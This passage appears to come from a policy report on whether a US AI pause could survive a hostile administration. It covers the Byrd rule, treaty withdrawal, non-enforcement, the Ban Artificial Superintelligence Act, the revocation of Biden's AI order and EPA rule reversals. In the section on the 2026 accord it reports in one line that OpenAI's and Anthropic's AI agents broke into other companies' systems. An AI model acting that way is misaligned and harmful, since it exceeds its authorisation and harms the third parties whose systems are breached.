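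The Byrd rule limits what such a bill may contain. Any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its effect on policy. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule. A plain ban on training large models neither raises nor spends money, so a majority opposed to the ban would struggle to repeal it this way. That majority could still withdraw money that the law had permanently assigned to the agency in charge, and might be able to reduce the fines to zero.

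After Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act through reconciliation in 2017, they used that year's tax bill to cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, but the requirement to have insurance stayed in the statute. In May 2025, the House passed a reconciliation bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money to satisfy the Byrd rule, and the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1.

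A party without 60 senators could also try to enact something close to a pause through reconciliation, such as a prohibitive tax on training runs above a compute threshold. Opponents would object that the revenue was incidental to the tax's policy aim. If the objection failed, a later majority could repeal the tax through the same procedure.

### Treaties

Two-thirds of the senators present must approve a US treaty, but presidents withdraw from treaties without Congress's approval. When Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court threw out the case in 1979 without deciding who had the power to end a treaty (*Goldwater v. Carter*). The main delay is the notice period in each treaty. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles,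 and the withdrawal took effect six months later. The next day Russia abandoned START II, another arms treaty.

If Congress had passed a law to carry out an AI treaty, that law would still bind American companies after a president withdrew from the treaty, until Congress repealed it. If the treaty were only between the United States and China, the president's withdrawal alone would free Chinese developers to resume at once while American ones remained under the pause. This would strengthen the argument for repeal.

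### Ending a policy without changing the text

A hostile successor can also leave a policy in force but stop it from having any effect. Formal survival means that the policy is still legally in force, and effective survival means that it still changes what companies do. Either can happen without the other. In his first week, Obama ordered the first steps towards closing the prison at Guantánamo Bay, but the Congressional Research Service noted 15 years later that it was still open. Conversely, Biden's AI order launched a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and data, and FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reports that the National Science Foundation was still running it after Trump had revoked the order.

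The quickest way to end a law's effect is to stop enforcing it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision to take no action against a violation. A recent example of nonenforcement is the TikTok law, which required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to American users. Both parties had supported the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, two days before it took effect. On his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the delay repeatedly until a sale went through a year later. Apple and Google risked fines of up to $5,000 per user, but they returned the app to their stores in February 2025 after the department assured them it would not enforce the law.

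Non-enforcement gives companies less security than repeal does. Prosecutors can generally bring federal charges up to five years after an offence, so if a company broke a pause in February 2033, a new president who took office in January 2037 would have a year to prosecute. The company could cite officials' assurances that it was safe as a defence, and the departing president could pardon its executives. A cautious firm might still comply with the pause under a government that had promised to ignore it, especially if individuals could go to prison for violations.

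An administration can also deprive an agency of the people it needs. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 until March 2022, and thousands of appeals piled up. Only Congress can abolish the Department of Education, but in March 2025 the Trump administration announced it would cut the department's staff by about half. In July the Supreme Court allowed the cuts to proceed while lawsuits continued.

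Opponents of a policy in Congress can also block its enforcement through the spending laws that Congress must pass every year, by attaching a clause that forbids an agency to spend money enforcing the policy. In December 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their medical-marijuana laws, and it renewed the clause year after year while marijuana stayed illegal under federal law. A spending law normally needs 60 votes in the Senate too, but few senators will shut down the government over one clause.

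When a law lets officials set a number, they can also change it. A compute threshold is especially easy to change, because few people outside the industry would notice a change from 10^25 to 10^27 operations. The officials would usually have to follow rulemaking procedure and give reasons. A court would hear a challenge only from someone who could show a concrete injury, which is hard to show for a model that nobody has trained yet.

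A government can also end a rule by refusing to defend it in court. The first Trump administration issued a rule that made it easier to deny permanent residence to immigrants who were likely to need public benefits. A federal judge in Illinois struck it down, and in March 2021 the Biden administration dropped its appeal. The ruling took effect the same day, whereas rescinding the rule would have taken a year or more. Republican-led states tried to take over the defence, but in 2022 the Supreme Court dismissed their case without deciding whether they could. If an AI company had a lawsuit pending against a pause when the government changed, and had won in a lower court, the new administration could end the pause in the same way.

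### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act under a hostile successor

The wording of a pause determines which of these methods would work against it. The most developed pause bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026 and Casar introduced in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. Neither bill has left committee, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the legislation in the new Congress, perhaps with changes.

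The bill contains a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The permanent ban applies to artificial superintelligence, which the sponsors have defined in more than one way. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* has a narrower definition that requires the system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design biological weapons.

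According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to advanced AI systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, and a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that figure every year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about twice that many operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet public. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model. The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules.

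Afterwards, developers would have to submit plans to the department before starting work on an advanced system and get its approval before deploying it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

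A president hostile to a regulator usually starts by leaving its posts empty. That would prolong this pause, because a department with no secretary and few staff could not meet the condition that ends it. Hostile senators could also prolong it by refusing to confirm a secretary, as could a hostile House by refusing to fund the department. After Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, Republican senators who wanted to weaken it held up the confirmation of a director until July 2013. A pause that depended on a confirmed director would have lasted three years longer.

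A president who supports the pause could exploit the same clause. Large departments nearly always have vacancies, so unless the bill defines "fully staffed" precisely, an administration could keep the pause going for years by leaving a few posts open. Companies would sue. A judge can order an agency to take a step that a statute requires, but is very unlikely to order a president to nominate someone.

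A president who opposed the pause and understood the bill would therefore staff the department as fast as possible. A bare Senate majority would confirm a secretary who shared the president's view, and the department would write the weakest rules that the statute allowed. The statute would override an order like Trump's Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing of new models, so the department could not drop the approval requirement, but it could approve every application within days. Notice and comment would take a year or more. The pause would then end lawfully under the statute's own terms, without the support of 60 senators.

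The successor's task would depend on how quickly the sponsors had moved. Suppose the bill became law in mid-2029 and the department opened a year later. If the department finished its rules in two years, the pause would end in mid-2032 under the government that had enacted it, and a new president taking office in January 2033 would have to rewrite finished rules. If the rules took four years, the average that the Government Accountability Office found, they would be due in mid-2034, so the new president would take over unfinished drafts and could complete them as he or she liked.

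A new government could also use the annual adjustment of the threshold to undo the pause, even while the rules were unfinished. If the secretary may raise the threshold without limit, one change from 10^25 to 10^28 operations would permit training runs a thousand times larger, equal to about five years of growth at the fourfold yearly rate assumed earlier. Leaving the threshold unchanged would also weaken the pause, though less visibly. If better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, as assumed earlier, then after four years a run of about 1.2 × 10^23 operations would match the capability of a 10^25 run at the start, and the pause would not cover it. Holding capability steady would require lowering the threshold every year, so even a secretary who supported the pause would have to keep tightening the rule against the companies' objections.

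Because the bill relies on prison terms, non-enforcement might work less well than it did with the TikTok law, which threatened companies with fines. An executive who trained a forbidden model in 2033 would be trusting the next two administrations not to prosecute. But companies could gain far more from leading in AI than from carrying one app, and they could ask for written assurances and promises of pardons.

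The Congressional Review Act would be a poor tool here. If Congress used it to strike down the department's safety rules soon after they were issued, the condition for ending the pause might no longer be met, and the department could not issue substantially the same rules again without a new law. Whether the pause would then resume depends on whether the final text ends it permanently when the rules are first issued.

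The permanent ban has no end condition, so a hostile administration could not end it by meeting one. Repeal would need 60 votes in the Senate as long as the filibuster lasted. But enforcing the ban requires someone to decide whether a given system exceeds human performance across most domains, and a secretary who opposed the ban could go four years without finding that any system did.

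## The 2023 AI executive order and its revocation in 2025

Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first American policy to use a compute threshold for AI. Donald Trump revoked it 448 days later, on his first day back in office. Presidential revocation was the quickest legal way to end it. The order is the obvious precedent for an AI pause identified with one party, although it did not pause any AI development.

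### What the order required

The order gave more than 100 tasks to about 50 federal agencies and offices, many of them on subjects far from catastrophic risk, such as hiring and visas. Section 4.2 came closest to regulating the developers. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had to collect information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The companies had to report:

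- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done to make it safer.

Until the government wrote its guidance on red-team tests, companies had to report any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, helped to find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

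The order allowed Commerce to set its own technical conditions for these duties. Until it did, they applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The 10^26 threshold was ten times as high as the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. A cluster of that capacity running at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

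Section 4.2 required companies to report on their training runs, but it did not let the government stop a run or hold back a release. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that allows the government, among other things, to question companies about industries that matter to national defence. Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, described the duty as "a survey requiring companies to share with us" each new training run and its safety data, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. A company that wilfully ignored such a survey would have committed a crime.

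### What had begun by January 2025

Commerce had 90 days to impose the reporting requirement. The day after that deadline, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the work agencies had finished. Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024) quotes the White House's claim that the government had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers of the most powerful AI systems to report, especially on safety tests. Commerce also ran a pilot survey that year but has not published the answers, so outsiders cannot tell how much officials learned.

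Regular reporting depended on a rule that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security did not propose until September 2024, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies would have had to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions. The bureau had not finished the rule when Biden left office, so the quarterly reports never began. It also had not finished a second rule, which would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computers to train large models.

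Even the interim duty had little to apply to. Epoch AI estimates that the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after the revocation. Some companies may have reported planned training runs before the revocation, since the order covered those too.

Other parts of the order were much further along. In March 2024 the president's budget office told agencies how to check their own AI systems before relying on them. The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute, a small testing body, within days of the order. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

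### The promise and the revocation

In December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it and linked it to the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican Party repeated the promise in its July 2024 platform, calling the order "dangerous" and saying that it slowed innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

Trump revoked the 2023 order with one line in Executive Order 14148. The note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* lists it as item (ggg) in section 2, which makes it the 59th of 78 presidential actions that Trump revoked together. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, expected the new administration to put less weight on safeguards and more on speeding up development.

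Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which committed the government to American dominance in AI and to systems free of "ideological bias". It gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. *Trump's Executive Order Calls for AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2025) treated this as the order's main task. The order also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite its guidance. The White House appears never to have published a list of what the review changed, so the table follows the main items one by one, including three policies from Biden's last weeks that did not rest on Executive Order 14110.

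| Policy | Fate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and safety tests | Ended | The duty lapsed in January 2025, and Commerce never finished the rule |
| Guidance on agencies' own use of AI | Rewritten | The version of April 2025 kept chief AI officers and required checks on "high-impact" uses |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed | It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and went on testing models |
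| Order on AI infrastructure (14 January 2025) | Kept for six months, then replaced | Trump revoked it in July 2025 but kept the idea of data centres on federal land |
| Order on cybersecurity (16 January 2025) | Rewritten in part | Trump struck out some subsections in June 2025 and left others |
| Chip diffusion rule (January 2025) | Ended | Commerce dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply |
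| Reports and technical guides already written | Kept | They remained available, and agencies could go on using them |

The guidance on agencies' use of AI changed less than one might expect after a switch in party control. Biden's version had separate categories for AI that affected people's safety and AI that affected their rights. Trump's version merged them and dropped much of the language about equity, but it still required agencies to test high-impact systems before using them and to stop using any that did not meet the minimum standards.

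Trump's handling of Biden's two orders from January 2025 suggests that he did not simply erase whatever Biden had signed. Frazier noted that Trump spared the infrastructure order on his first day, perhaps because he wanted the AI industry to grow. Trump later replaced it, removing its clean-energy conditions and speeding up permits. He amended Biden's cybersecurity order subsection by subsection, which is slower than revoking it (Federal Register, 2025). Among other parts, he struck out a plan to make software suppliers prove to the government that they wrote their code securely.

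### The chip diffusion rule

Commerce issued the chip diffusion rule a week before Biden left office. The rule let eighteen close allies buy advanced American AI chips almost freely, limited how many most other countries could buy, and kept countries such as China barred. It also restricted exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it until the formal notice came, so the rule lost its practical effect while it was still formally in force.

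Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, publicly attacked the rule on the day Biden's officials announced it. Anthropic supported it and wanted parts of it tightened. The rule was also easier to drop than most, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual requirements for public comment and from most review by judges. Nobody could force Commerce to defend its reasons, as car insurers had forced the Reagan administration to do over airbags. A pause that relied on export-control powers would be as easy to drop.

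### The work that was already finished

The revocation arguably came too late to change much. Most of the order consisted of single tasks with deadlines, and most of the deadlines had passed. By July 2024 agencies had reported completing every action due within 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Revoking the order could not undo the effect of reports people had already read. The technical guides on managing the risks of generative AI stayed on the website of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses the testing centre. Some programmes also kept running, including the research computing pilot described earlier.

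The administration that set the tasks also counted how many were finished, and many of them were plans and guidance rather than changes in what companies did. The duty to report on training, by contrast, had no final deadline, and it was the part that the revocation stopped. A pause would also be a continuing duty.

### Oversight after the revocation

The testing institute survived even though bills to establish it in law had failed in 2024. More than 60 companies, trade groups and non-profits had asked Congress to pass one. In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "Safety" from the institute's name and complained that earlier officials had used national security as an excuse for regulation and censorship. A month later, the action plan that Trump had ordered gave the renamed centre the job of evaluating the most advanced models for national-security risks, which was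 much of what it had been doing under Biden.

In May 2026 the centre signed new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests he signed it in response to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models.

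Under the order, officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier outline allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

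Participation in the testing scheme is voluntary. Section 3(c) rules out reading that part of the order as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model, so agencies cannot turn the scheme into a licensing system on their own. The order also does not apply to the decision to train a model, which is where most pause proposals would intervene.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that some of the tasks in Trump's text resembled those in Biden's revoked order. Trump nevertheless begins the text by praising his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the previous one.

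The administration finished the voluntary testing scheme in August 2026 after a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. It did not publish the scheme (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring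 in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent board members oversee it all. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nobody can enforce it in court, though its text allows for turning the measures into law later.

On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Biden had also started with promises, obtaining them from 15 companies before he signed his order. The accord has fewer signatories but is more specific about auditors and boards.

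In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force told AI companies to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due early in 2027.

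The new name comes from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on the day of the accord. The order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on companies. The testing centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

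The centre has grown weaker as the government's interest in testing has grown. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear officials could now soften the centre's findings to please the industry, though others think being closer to Trump might bring it more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

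| Function | Under Biden, just before the revocation | Under Trump, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about large training runs | Compulsory survey above 10^26 operations, with a permanent rule unfinished | No federal duty to report them |
| Testing models before release | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary, with more developers and a 30-day period of access |
| Deciding which models matter | The amount of computation used in training | Classified tests of cyber ability, with the NSA's director deciding |
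| Publishing test results | The institute published some | The centre has stopped publishing |
| Outside audits | No requirement | Six companies have promised them |

Testing has therefore returned, and it is stronger in some ways. Biden's order required companies to report the results of their own tests to the government, whereas Trump's scheme lets officials examine models directly, using classified tests and the NSA's expertise. The scheme is weaker because companies can decline, and narrower because the classified tests cover cyberattacks but not biological weapons, although the accord calls for companies to monitor for biological and chemical threats themselves. The government has not regained a legal right to know who is training which models. Enforcing a pause would start with that information, since inspectors cannot stop a training run they do not know about.

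Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would make testing compulsory by requiring developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and a company would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could release the model. The bill would go further than anything Biden ordered, but it will lapse in January unless this Congress passes it first.

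### What the case can tell us about a pause

The order was about as easy to undo as a policy can be. The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for its reporting requirement, still allowed the Commerce Department to ask companies the same questions after the revocation, but the new administration chose not to. The case is therefore good evidence of what a hostile successor might want, but it does not show much about whether that successor could remove a pause that Congress had written into law.

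It is harder to say why the new administration wanted the order gone. The mass revocation suggests that Trump revoked it partly because Biden had signed it, since he cannot have had a detailed objection to each of 78 actions. The later return of similar testing under new names also suggests this. But Biden signed the infrastructure order too, and Trump kept it for six months. Ideology explains part of the difference. Republicans objected to the 2023 order's language on discrimination and misinformation, and Trump gave censorship as his reason before the industry had much visible influence on his campaign.

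Industry probably mattered too. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest in AI start-ups, endorsed Trump in July 2024, partly because of Biden's AI policy. Another investor, David Sacks, became Trump's adviser on AI. The policies that companies had to obey, such as the reports and the limits on chip sales, ended, while the testing that large developers had accepted and had asked Congress to fund continued. Industry influence could explain this pattern, but so could a general Republican dislike of compulsory rules, and one case is not enough to tell which. If the industry's interests were the main cause, a pause would be at greater risk of reversal than the order was, because the order only required some paperwork and a pause would stop companies from developing their next models. A pause passed with Republican votes would face that risk too.

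The order's weakness also meant that few people had much to lose from its revocation. It had not stopped companies from training any model, so revoking it did not clear the way for new ones. A president who lifted a pause, by contrast, would be responsible for whatever companies trained next, and might therefore hesitate. Trump's shift in 2026 shows that events can move a hostile successor partway back to the earlier policy, at least towards voluntary testing.

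Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, 498 days after revoking Biden's order, which had itself been in force for less time than that. If the 2023 order had been a pause and Trump had restored it in full in June 2026, the largest possible training run would have grown about thirtyfold during the gap, assuming as before that effective computation grows twelvefold a year. That estimate excludes any catch-up on growth the pause had held back.

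## Environmental rules reversed by successive administrations

American environmental policy has been through three changes of party in the White House since 2015 (in 2017, 2021 and 2025), compared with one for Biden's AI order. Most of that policy was also harder to undo than an executive order, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had made it through formal rules. An AI pause would have the same protection if Congress left its details to an agency.

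A federal rule usually takes effect about two months after the agency publishes it, but companies may not have to comply until years later. Several of the rules below were in force for more than a year without changing what any company did.

### Carbon limits on power stations

In August 2015 Barack Obama's EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, which set each state a target for the carbon dioxide from its existing power stations. According to National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026), EPA based the targets largely on shifting generation to cleaner sources, such as from coal to gas or wind, rather than on better equipment at each plant. More than two dozen states sued. On 9 February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the plan by five votes to four, before the court of appeals had heard the case.

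Donald Trump's EPA replaced the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan in 2019 with the Affordable Clean Energy Rule, which required only modest efficiency improvements at coal plants. An appeals court struck that rule down on 19 January 2021, the day before Joe Biden took office. In June 2022 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in *West Virginia v. EPA* and ruled that Congress had not empowered EPA to base emissions limits on shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The majority relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political significance. The ruling revived Trump's rule, but Biden's EPA postponed its deadlines.

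In 2024 Biden's EPA issued the Carbon Pollution Standards, which would have required coal plants planning to run for many more years to capture 90 percent of their carbon dioxide from January 2032. Trump's EPA repealed most of the standards in September 2026. According to National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026), the agency had concluded that capture at that level had not been adequately demonstrated, cost too much and could not be installed in time. Gopal's *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt* (2026) reported that opponents sued within a day of the repeal's publication.

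| Rule | Issued | President's party | Formally in force | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Power Plan | August 2015 | Democratic | 22 December 2015 to 9 February 2016 (49 days) | Supreme Court suspension, then repeal by EPA in 2019 |
| Affordable Clean Energy Rule | June 2019 | Republican | 6 September 2019 to 19 January 2021 (16 months) | Appeals court, then repeal of the revived rule in 2024 |
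| Carbon Pollution Standards | April 2024 | Democratic | 8 July 2024 to 16 November 2026 (28 months), with some limits on new gas plants still in force | New EPA rule |

Each of the three rules gave companies deadlines some years away and ended before those deadlines arrived, so none ever required an existing power station to emit less.

Obama's limits on new power stations, which EPA published in October 2015 alongside the Clean Power Plan, have fared better and are still in force after 11 years and three changes of party. Hardly any American company has wanted to build a coal plant in that time, so nobody has had much reason to fight to remove them. EPA now proposes to repeal these limits too, arguing that it has no authority over greenhouse gases from power stations.

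### Greenhouse gas standards for cars

EPA's power over car emissions comes from section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act, which tells the head of EPA to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that "in his judgment" contributes to air pollution likely to endanger public health or welfare (quoted in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). The text does not mention greenhouse gases, and official opinion on whether it covers them has changed repeatedly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA's chief lawyer thought in 1998, under Bill Clinton, that the agency could regulate carbon dioxide, but the chief lawyer under George W. Bush concluded in 2003 that it could not. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases were pollutants under the Act.

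Obama's EPA then issued the endangerment finding of December 2009, which formally concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that vehicles contribute to the danger. The finding meant that the Clean Air Act required EPA to set emission standards for vehicles. The standards set a target for the average emissions of all the cars a company makes in a model year, so model years are the best measure of how long each version lasted.

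| Standards | Published | President's party | Model years planned | Model years applied | What ended them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First standards | May 2010 | Democratic | 2012–2016 | All 5 | Nothing, they ran their course |
| Second standards | October 2012 | Democratic | 2017–2025 | 2017–2020 (4 of 9) | New EPA rule |
| Trump's weaker standards | April 2020 | Republican | 2021–2026 | 2021–2022 (2 of 6) | New EPA rule |
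| Biden's revision | December 2021 | Democratic | 2023–2026 | 2023–2025 and part of 2026 | Rescission in 2026 |
| Biden's later standards | April 2024 | Democratic | 2027–2032 | No complete year | Rescission in 2026 |

Of the vehicle emissions standards, only those from 2010 lasted as long as intended. The Obama administration finished them 15 months after taking office, and the last model year they covered was on sale before Obama left office. The 2024 standards never applied to a full year's production.

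In his first term Trump slowed the yearly tightening of the standards from about 5 percent to 1.5 percent, but he kept the endangerment finding, so EPA still had to have some standards. In his second term EPA rescinded the finding. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) dates the rescission to 12 February 2026 and calls it the largest deregulatory action in American history. The rescission took effect on 20 April, after the finding had been in force for 16 years and three months. EPA also released manufacturers from any remaining duty to measure and report emissions from cars they had already built.

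An agency must explain itself more fully when it contradicts its own factual findings, but EPA avoided this requirement. It had proposed to argue that the science of 2009 was overstated, but Mondaq's *EPA's Rescission Of GHG Endangerment Finding Sets Up A High‑Stakes Legal Fight* reports that it dropped all its scientific arguments from the final version. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) instead rests on the claim that Congress never gave the agency power to regulate vehicles because of global climate change, so EPA did not need to settle the scientific dispute.

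EPA also argued that the standards were futile. It calculated that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by only 0.037 °C by 2100, since most emissions come from other countries. A government that wanted to lift an AI pause could make both arguments without rebutting the safety tests behind it. It could claim that the agency had lacked the power to impose the pause, and that stopping American companies was pointless while Chinese ones carried on. If Congress had expressly ordered the pause, the claim about power would fail, but opponents could still use the claim about China to argue for repeal.

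EPA's cost estimates did not prevent the reversal either. In 2024 it estimated that its newest car and truck standards would bring net benefits of about $2.3 trillion by 2055. In 2026 it estimated that abolishing all the standards would also bring net benefits, of up to $920 billion, in three of the four scenarios it modelled. The Congressional Research Service warns that the figures are hard to compare, partly because EPA put no dollar value on health effects or climate damage in the later analysis.

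A group of 17 health and environmental organisations and another of 24 states and various cities and counties have challenged the rescission (Mondaq, *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). A group of young plaintiffs asked the court to suspend the rescission while it considers the case, but the judges refused on 5 October (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*, 2026).

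Opponents of EPA's rescission of the endangerment finding have a good chance of defeating it in court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) calls EPA's attempts to avoid *Massachusetts v. EPA* "wholly unpersuasive", even though its author once drafted a brief arguing for the reading of the Clean Air Act that EPA now adopts. He thinks that if the Supreme Court misread the law in 2007, Congress should correct the error. But if the courts accept EPA's reading, a later Democratic president could not simply make the finding again, so this reversal could last longer than the earlier ones.

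State standards gave partial protection against federal reversals. California may set stricter car standards than the federal ones if EPA grants it a waiver, and other states may copy them. Trump withdrew California's waiver in 2019, Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2025 Congress voted to cancel newer waivers under the Congressional Review Act, although the Senate parliamentarian had advised that the Act did not apply. *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that a lower court has blocked EPA's decision to make the waivers subject to such a vote and that the administration has appealed.

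### The definition of protected waters

The Clean Water Act of 1972 protects "the waters of the United States" without defining the term. The definition determines, for example, whether a farmer or builder needs a federal permit to fill a wetland. EPA's *About Waters of the United States* traces the attempts to define the term. EPA and the Army, which share responsibility for the definition, adopted one in the mid-1980s. In 2006 the Supreme Court split over its reach, with four justices favouring a narrow test, four a broad one, and Anthony Kennedy proposing a third that covered wetlands with a "significant nexus" to navigable waters.

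| Definition | Published | President's party | In force | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Rule | June 2015 | Democratic | 28 August to 9 October 2015 in 37 states (42 days), then August 2018 to December 2019 in about half the states (16 months) | Courts, then a new rule |
| Return to the 1980s text | October 2019 | Republican | 23 December 2019 to 22 June 2020 (6 months) | New rule by the same administration |
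| Navigable Waters Protection Rule | April 2020 | Republican | 22 June 2020 to 30 August 2021 (14 months) | Federal court in Arizona |
| Revised definition | January 2023 | Democratic | Since 20 March 2023 (3 years and 8 months), now in 24 states | Still in force where courts have not blocked it |

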